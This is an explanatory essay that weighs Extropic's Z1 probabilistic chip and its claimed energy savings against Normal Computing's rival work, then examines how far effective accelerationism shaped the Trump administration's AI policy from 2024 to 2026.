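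In the summer of 2026, Extropic revealed Z1, its chip meant for real workloads. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to sixteen neighbours, measures less than twelve millimetres across and uses less than one watt. By then the company had finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and it plans early access in 2027. It also plans cards with sixteen chips each and a cluster with a billion p-bits, which would need about 3,700 chips.

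UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* presents Kerem Çamsarı's project, which has nearly four times as many p-bits as Z1 and extends beyond a single chip. Z1 therefore will not be the largest probabilistic computer, and any advantage Extropic has will have to be in energy.

### Ten thousand times less energy

Extropic's best-known claim is that its hardware could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. The evidence is a paper by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. Verdon and McCourt co-wrote it, and Extropic funded the work.

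The paper begins with a weakness of energy-based models. Suppose the connection in the two-bit example is three times as strong, so that E = −3x₁x₂. The bits now agree 99.75% of the time, but a pair at +1, +1 will move to −1, −1 only about once in 400 updates. A model of real pictures has the same problem on a huge scale. The better it separates dogs from aeroplanes, the longer the sampler keeps producing dogs, and the more energy it uses before it produces an independent picture.

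Jelinčič and colleagues avoid this with a chain of energy-based models, which they call a denoising thermodynamic model. The chain starts from random bits, and each model removes some of the noise. At each step, one part of the energy ties the new picture to the noisier one before it, and a second, learned part makes it look more like the training data. The first part keeps the sampler near its starting point, so the sampler rarely has to cross between distant groups of pictures.

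They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, after reducing every pixel to black or white. They judged quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and estimated the energy for each new image with this formula:

energy = T × K × L² × E_cell

Here T is the number of models in the chain, K the number of Gibbs iterations for each, L² the number of p-bits in each square grid and E_cell the energy of one update. With eight models, 250 iterations, a 70 by 70 grid and about 2 femtojoules per update (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), each image takes roughly 20 billionths of a joule.

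Jelinčič and colleagues generated these images by simulating the chip on GPUs. In the laboratory they measured only one type of circuit, the source of random bits. It responded to the control voltage as required, and after about 100 nanoseconds its output no longer depended on its previous state. They estimated that circuit's energy use from simulations with the manufacturer's transistor models, and calculated the energy used for timing, control and communication from physical models. They call the result a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

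The paper estimates the GPU's energy use by dividing the number of operations a conventional image model needs by the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which understates what a GPU really uses. So if the estimate for the TSU is right, the ratio may be too low. But a GPU is a general-purpose machine, and the paper does not compare the TSU with a digital chip designed for small black-and-white pictures. The algorithm also matters as much as the hardware, since the simulated chip needed several orders of magnitude more energy when it ran one large energy-based model instead of a chain.

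Z1's published specifications are too loose to check the estimate, so someone will have to measure the energy per update on a working chip. If every p-bit updated 50 million times a second, the advertised minimum, and the chip used one watt, each update would use about 74 femtojoules, 37 times the paper's figure. The actual energy may be far lower, since one watt is an upper limit.

Extropic's wording has nevertheless become firmer. In October 2025 it wrote that its method "could" be 10,000 times more efficient, and cited its simulations in the same sentence. By summer 2026 it said that programs compiled for its hardware "can" be up to 10,000 times more efficient "for the right workloads".

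npj Unconventional Computing published the paper in 2026. Before then, Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* had noted that the work was not yet peer-reviewed. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, reporting on the journal version, stressed that only the random-number circuit physically existed and that scaling to larger AI workloads remained unresolved. Extropic also released the code and paid an outside researcher to replicate the paper. Such a replication can confirm that the simulated model makes the pictures, but not how much electricity a real chip will use.

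### What happens with larger models

A second experiment in the paper gets less attention but is probably a better guide to practical energy savings. Black-and-white pixels represent most data poorly, so Jelinčič and colleagues trained a small conventional neural network to translate colour photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into binary codes. The thermodynamic model learned to generate new codes, and the network turned them back into pictures. The combined system matched a conventional generator while using a neural network about ten times smaller, and they estimated the total energy saving at roughly a factor of ten.

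The energy saving falls from 10,000-fold to tenfold because a system that keeps a tenth of the original digital work still needs about a tenth of the original energy, even if the thermodynamic part uses none. Jelinčič and colleagues call this system a naive first attempt and expect better designs to move more of the work onto the TSU. That is plausible, but they also found that enlarging the energy-based models without adding connections could make the results worse, and wiring limits how many connections a chip can have.

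Extropic had reportedly set out to run language models, which its image experiments did not directly test, and it turned to them in September 2026. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces a family of models resembling the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and estimates that running them with Z1 would take less than a hundredth of the energy needed on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Each output in these models has only four incoming connections, and FPGAs carry out the operations that Z1 cannot.

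A hundredfold saving would still be enormous for the AI industry, but Extropic calls the investigation preliminary, and the figure is again an estimate for hardware that is not yet available. The method also departs from the company's original case for its chips. In 2025 Extropic said that TSUs skip matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of neural networks, and sample directly from complex distributions. For Z1T, it instead averages the output of many p-bits to get ordinary numbers that a neural network can use. Because these are new models with sparse connections, the estimate does not show how large the saving would be for an existing language model, or whether a sparse one could match the best of them.

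Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* makes a related objection, that probabilistic bits require users to train new models. Normal is a competitor with an interest in saying so, but Extropic agrees that new models are needed and has called for "a great algorithmic migration" to its hardware. The companies disagree about whether enough people will make the switch. A large enough cut in electricity bills might persuade them, so the measured saving on Z1 is again the crucial number.

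### Normal Computing and the money

Former employees of Google X and Google Brain founded Normal in 2022, the year Verdon founded Extropic, and both companies want to use physical fluctuations to do some of a computer's work. Normal's first prototype was a circuit board with eight connected electrical oscillators, which behave like weights joined by springs. When a single weight on a spring is shaken at random, its average squared movement is inversely proportional to the spring's stiffness. With eight connected oscillators, the pattern of fluctuations gives the inverse of a matrix of connection strengths, a calculation that is common in engineering and machine learning.

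Normal's board performed this calculation, giving the company a small working demonstration of its idea. But the natural noise was too weak to drive the circuit, Quanta reports, and the researchers had to add more with a random-number generator, which used energy. Normal's energy advantage was therefore also a projection. Its later chip, CN101, uses digital processing on silicon, which the company says is easier to scale up. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, presents CN101 as the first of its kind, but Extropic dates X0 to a year earlier, so which company came first depends on what counts as thermodynamic computing.

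Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who works on such machines, told Quanta that the designs so far are "only as capable as the small digital neural networks of around 1990". In his own simulation, a thermodynamic computer reconstructed a picture from noise while giving off roughly 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network would, a far larger ratio than Extropic's 10,000. Enormous ratios are evidently easy to obtain in this field's simulations, and they are weak evidence of how much energy a complete machine will save.

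Investors were still funding the attempt in March 2026, when Normal raised $50 million in a round led by Samsung Catalyst (Goldman 2026, *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*). The round brought its total funding to more than $85 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Normal Computing raises $50M to tackle the soaring energy demands* (2026). That total is about six times the size of Extropic's seed round.

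The US government is Extropic's largest prospective backer. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven semiconductor companies, including a letter offering Extropic up to $75 million. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* says that the department will do further checks before making any final award, and that it will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company. Government ownership would be slightly at odds with the free-market views that made Extropic's founder known.

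The letter is not binding, and Extropic (2026) says the money also depends on final agreements and technical milestones. The company wants to use the money to build the first Z1 clusters, have an American factory make a successor called Z1.5, and test Z1's performance on generative-AI benchmarks.

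## Effective accelerationism in the politics of the tech right, 2024 and 2025

Marc Andreessen, one of e/acc's best-known admirers, who had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. A former partner at his firm later helped write the White House's AI policy, and in 2026 the Trump administration offered Extropic money. Commentators began to describe the tech right, the technology founders and investors who backed Trump or his programme around the 2024 election, as accelerationist. This could mean that they called themselves e/acc, that they shared its aims, or that e/acc caused the administration's policy. The evidence for shared aims is strong, but only a few of them seem to have used the label, and there is very little evidence that the movement caused anything the government did.

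### What Verdon wanted from politics

E/acc initially drew support from both the left and the right. In an informal Twitter poll reported by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists split about evenly between the two. Jezos said the old culture war between left and right had given way to a culture war over growth.

Verdon discussed his own politics with the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 December 2024, six weeks after the election. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* asks in its headline whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, which many Americans value as a check on the state, so an equivalent for AI would presumably protect people's right to own and run powerful models. The interview also covered why open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify,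 does not need regulation. Verdon wanted AGI to arrive quickly and to stay beyond the control of any single company or government.

These ideas depend on one another. A right to own a powerful model means little if a few companies keep all such models to themselves, so the right depends on open-source releases. It also depends on cheap hardware, because a person with one computer can't compete with a company running the same model on 100,000 GPUs. Verdon presented Extropic's work as part of the answer, so his politics again matched his business interests. The proposal, like bayeslord's case for spreading models early, makes people safer only if AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

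He explained his distrust of regulators more fully in *The Accelerationists*, a Longview podcast episode from November 2025. He argued that frightened people give up their freedom to committees that promise to keep them safe, which gives the committees a reason to keep them frightened. He blamed overregulation for the high cost of housing, education and new drugs.

But he also said that "you need some legislation", although he called markets a far better way to align incentives than top-down rules. He expected people to influence advanced AI without fully controlling it, roughly as interest rates influence an economy, and he thought some money should go to safety research. These views are much milder than "accelerate or die", the slogan he repeated in the same interview.

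### The 2024 election

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave practical reasons for backing Trump that did not require any belief in e/acc. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the claim that the future of their business was "literally at stake". According to a Washington Post report that Anchorage Daily News (2024) carried after the election, they wanted clear rules for their firm's multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency portfolio and more investment in AI and defence start-ups to help the United States compete with China.

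Some of the people celebrating in November sounded more like effective accelerationists. Augustus Doricko, who runs a cloud-seeding start-up called Rainmaker, said that Trump and Elon Musk could "accelerate America by a thousand years" by investing in futuristic technology and deregulating it. He called the election a miracle because the winners believed in colonising Mars and controlling the weather. Business Insider reported that Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned "effective accelerationism" in his comments on the result.

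Others welcomed the result on narrower grounds. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the storage company Box, had campaigned for Kamala Harris. He now hoped for lower corporate taxes and for Musk to moderate Trump, though he still worried about limits on skilled immigration. Many technology leaders who had not endorsed Trump were also unhappy with the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Its scrutiny of large mergers annoyed start-up founders and investors who hoped to sell their companies to technology giants.

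Congratulations from technology executives are therefore poor evidence that they had changed their views. Veena Dubal, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, told the Post that the executives had calculated that opposing Trump in public was not "economically or politically advantageous". The tech right was a small group with a great deal of money and access, and most voters in the region backed Harris. She won nearly 80% of the vote in San Francisco and around 70% in the Silicon Valley counties to the south.

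### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

In December 2024 Trump picked David Sacks, an investor, podcaster and ally of Musk, as his "AI & Crypto Czar". Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) reported that the incoming administration had vowed to deregulate cryptocurrency, reverse Biden's executive order on AI and beat China. Sacks recruited Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz until November 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the administration's ties to business. Michael Kratsios, who had served in Trump's first administration, became the president's science adviser.

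Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office and commissioned an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Sacks and Krishnan worked on it, and Kratsios was one of its signatories. The plan called for agencies to remove rules that hindered AI, and it encouraged open-source models, as Verdon would have wanted. It also called for tighter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, which is harder to reconcile with a belief in free markets. Fortune (2025) reports that, at an event to promote the plan, Vice President JD Vance told a cheering audience that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders".

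Sacks also had the same opponents as e/acc. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 he attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed billion-dollar effort to turn the public against AI. "Doomer" was a favourite e/acc insult, but by then many people outside the movement used it too.

The officials' policies overlapped heavily with what e/acc wanted, but this is weak evidence that they belonged to the movement, because many people outside it also want AI sooner. Longview's other guest was Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, who also wants advanced AI as quickly as possible but dislikes being called an accelerationist. The same episode features Alex Williams, a British academic who hopes for socialist reasons that machines will take over dangerous and tedious work.

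Andreessen and Garry Tan openly used the "e/acc" label, but neither wrote the Action Plan. The New Atlantis lists Jim O'Neill, a science investor who became deputy health secretary in 2025, among the people whose attention e/acc had caught. It says some of those people added "e/acc" to their profiles, but this doesn't show that O'Neill did. There is no comparable evidence for Sacks, Krishnan or Kratsios.

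Much of the accelerationist labelling came from outsiders. In November 2024 the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House warned of a "techno-accelerationist streak" in the coming Trump administration. In *Silicon Valley’s national security pivot will only accelerate* (2024), it raised the concern that Trump might abandon the cautious approach to military AI that Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had just endorsed. Forbes wrote about accelerationists again on 19 February 2025, but Best of AI's *AI Doomers Versus AI Accelerationists Locked In Battle For Future Of Humanity* (2025) summarises that article as a survey of the debate over whether AI threatens humanity, a separate subject from Trump's coalition.

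### Did the administration run on accelerationism?

Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, makes the fullest case for a causal link. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) argues that a shared strategy held together the unlikely alliance between the far right and technology billionaires. He defines accelerationism as hastening the collapse of existing institutions, on the assumption that the result is desirable enough to justify ordinary people's suffering along the way. He traces it from Nick Land through the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wanted a chief executive to rule the United States as a monarch, to Verdon and Andreessen.

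Metcalf's evidence from government comes mainly from DOGE, the cost-cutting operation that Musk led. DOGE cut the civil service while officials began using AI systems to manage staff and budgets. Metcalf thinks these changes are connected, because whoever controls the models also controls the decisions they make and the values built into them. He adds that the best explanation for the administration's deep cuts to biomedical research is a belief that AI could soon replace most scientists.

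Metcalf's point about control is good, and it would hold whatever the officials believed. His link to e/acc is much weaker. He quotes Verdon's remark that "we're trying to solve culture by engineering", which suggests some impatience with ordinary politics. But a central government running the country through AI systems that it alone controls is close to what Verdon says he fears most. If Metcalf is right about DOGE, it was closer to carrying out Yarvin's programme than Verdon's. Metcalf's explanation of the research cuts is also a guess, since an administration that wanted to spend less and distrusted universities had other reasons to make them.

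The dates also weaken the case for e/acc's influence. Metcalf's best quotation about escaping democratic persuasion comes from Peter Thiel, who called technology an "incredible alternative to politics" in 2010, twelve years before the first e/acc newsletter. Axios likewise noted that the industry's conservative and libertarian wing had complained for years that Washington stifled innovation. If these men already held such views, they did not get them from e/acc, though it may have given them a slogan.

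Asparouhova took almost the opposite position in a radio interview the day after Trump's inauguration. In Marketplace's *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), she called e/acc "not really a coherent ideology" and compared it to an umbrella over several small subcultures that shared a pride in their work. She thought the label had probably peaked in 2024, because a more general confidence had replaced it. Outsiders were therefore applying the label to Trump's coalition at about the time insiders were losing interest in it.

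She also denied that the industry had simply moved right, describing it as politically homeless. She said the election mattered because technologists finally had "a seat at the table". In her view, they wanted a more efficient government that would remove obstacles for them, and did not want to abolish it.

Her account fits the followers better than the founders, whose *Notes* set out a doctrine in some detail, though its physics is shaky. She is also a sympathetic observer, and her description of technologists who only want government to work better looks generous compared with what Metcalf reports about DOGE. But she explains more of the evidence than he does, because a general mood can account for Doricko, Pincus and the executives who only wanted lower taxes, while his explanation requires them to share a plan.

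Neither of them shows that e/acc changed a particular decision. Longview's host says that Verdon's posts won attention in Washington and that Trump and Vance embraced some of his ideas, but he does not say which ideas or how the two men came across them. The most plausible link is Andreessen, who adopted the label and whose former partner worked on the Action Plan. E/acc could have influenced policy through him, but showing that it did would require evidence that the policy would otherwise have been different. Andreessen's firm had strong financial reasons to seek lighter regulation anyway.

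### A "decel" in the White House

Some critics thought the accelerationists had not got what they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* called the movement's own candidate a "decel", its favourite insult, and compared the movement's supporters to people methodically shooting off their own toes.

Tariffs and the loss of researchers are the strongest grounds for the charge. Tariffs can raise the price of the imported equipment that data centres and laboratories need. AI companies also depend on scientists from abroad, and the Post noted that Trump had slowed visa processing in his first term. Trump plainly did not want AI slowed down, so he was not a decel in the strict sense. But e/acc supporters judge policies by how fast they let technology grow, and give little weight to the intentions behind them.

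The charge also exposes a problem with Metcalf's argument. He attributes the research cuts to accelerationism, but an accelerationist who wanted more science could call the same cuts deceleration. If both descriptions fit, "accelerationism" explains little about why the administration made the cuts.

Trump's populist supporters complained, conversely, that he was giving the accelerationists too much. In February 2025 The Japan Times ran a column by a journalist who had recently interviewed Andreessen and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Andreessen hoped an alliance with the right would free Silicon Valley from progressive ideology and from the AI rules Biden had wanted to impose. Bannon saw an unrestrained Silicon Valley as another form of the globalism Trump had campaigned against in 2016. He also feared a post-human future in which the elite aspired to become cyborgs and machines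 made ordinary people obsolete.

On this last point Bannon sounds much like Metcalf, who accuses the same investors of wanting machines to replace or dominate humanity. Verdon's writings lend some support to both men's criticism, since the *Notes* disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life. The columnist expected the quarrel to outlast several administrations because it concerns the purpose of technology, which the coalition's agreement on immigration and "wokeness" does not settle.

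### Where the movement stood in late 2026

Two of the officials most closely associated with the Action Plan left their posts in 2026. Sacks stepped down as special adviser on 26 March, and Krishnan left in June. Sacks kept some influence, as the Revolving Door Project reports that the day before he stepped down, Trump named him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg.

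Verdon was still arguing for e/acc, now under both of his names, and his themes had changed little since 2022. In April he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists the subjects as whether anyone can or should steer AI, the danger of concentrated power, and who benefits from open-source systems. In July Verdon gave a long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu. The chapters in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* include "Accelerate or Die", the physics of e/acc and the case for a pause.

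People close to the government had meanwhile begun attacking effective altruism, the movement's old rival. On 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised, over an image of the Pentagon. According to Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026), the account wrote in the caption that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".
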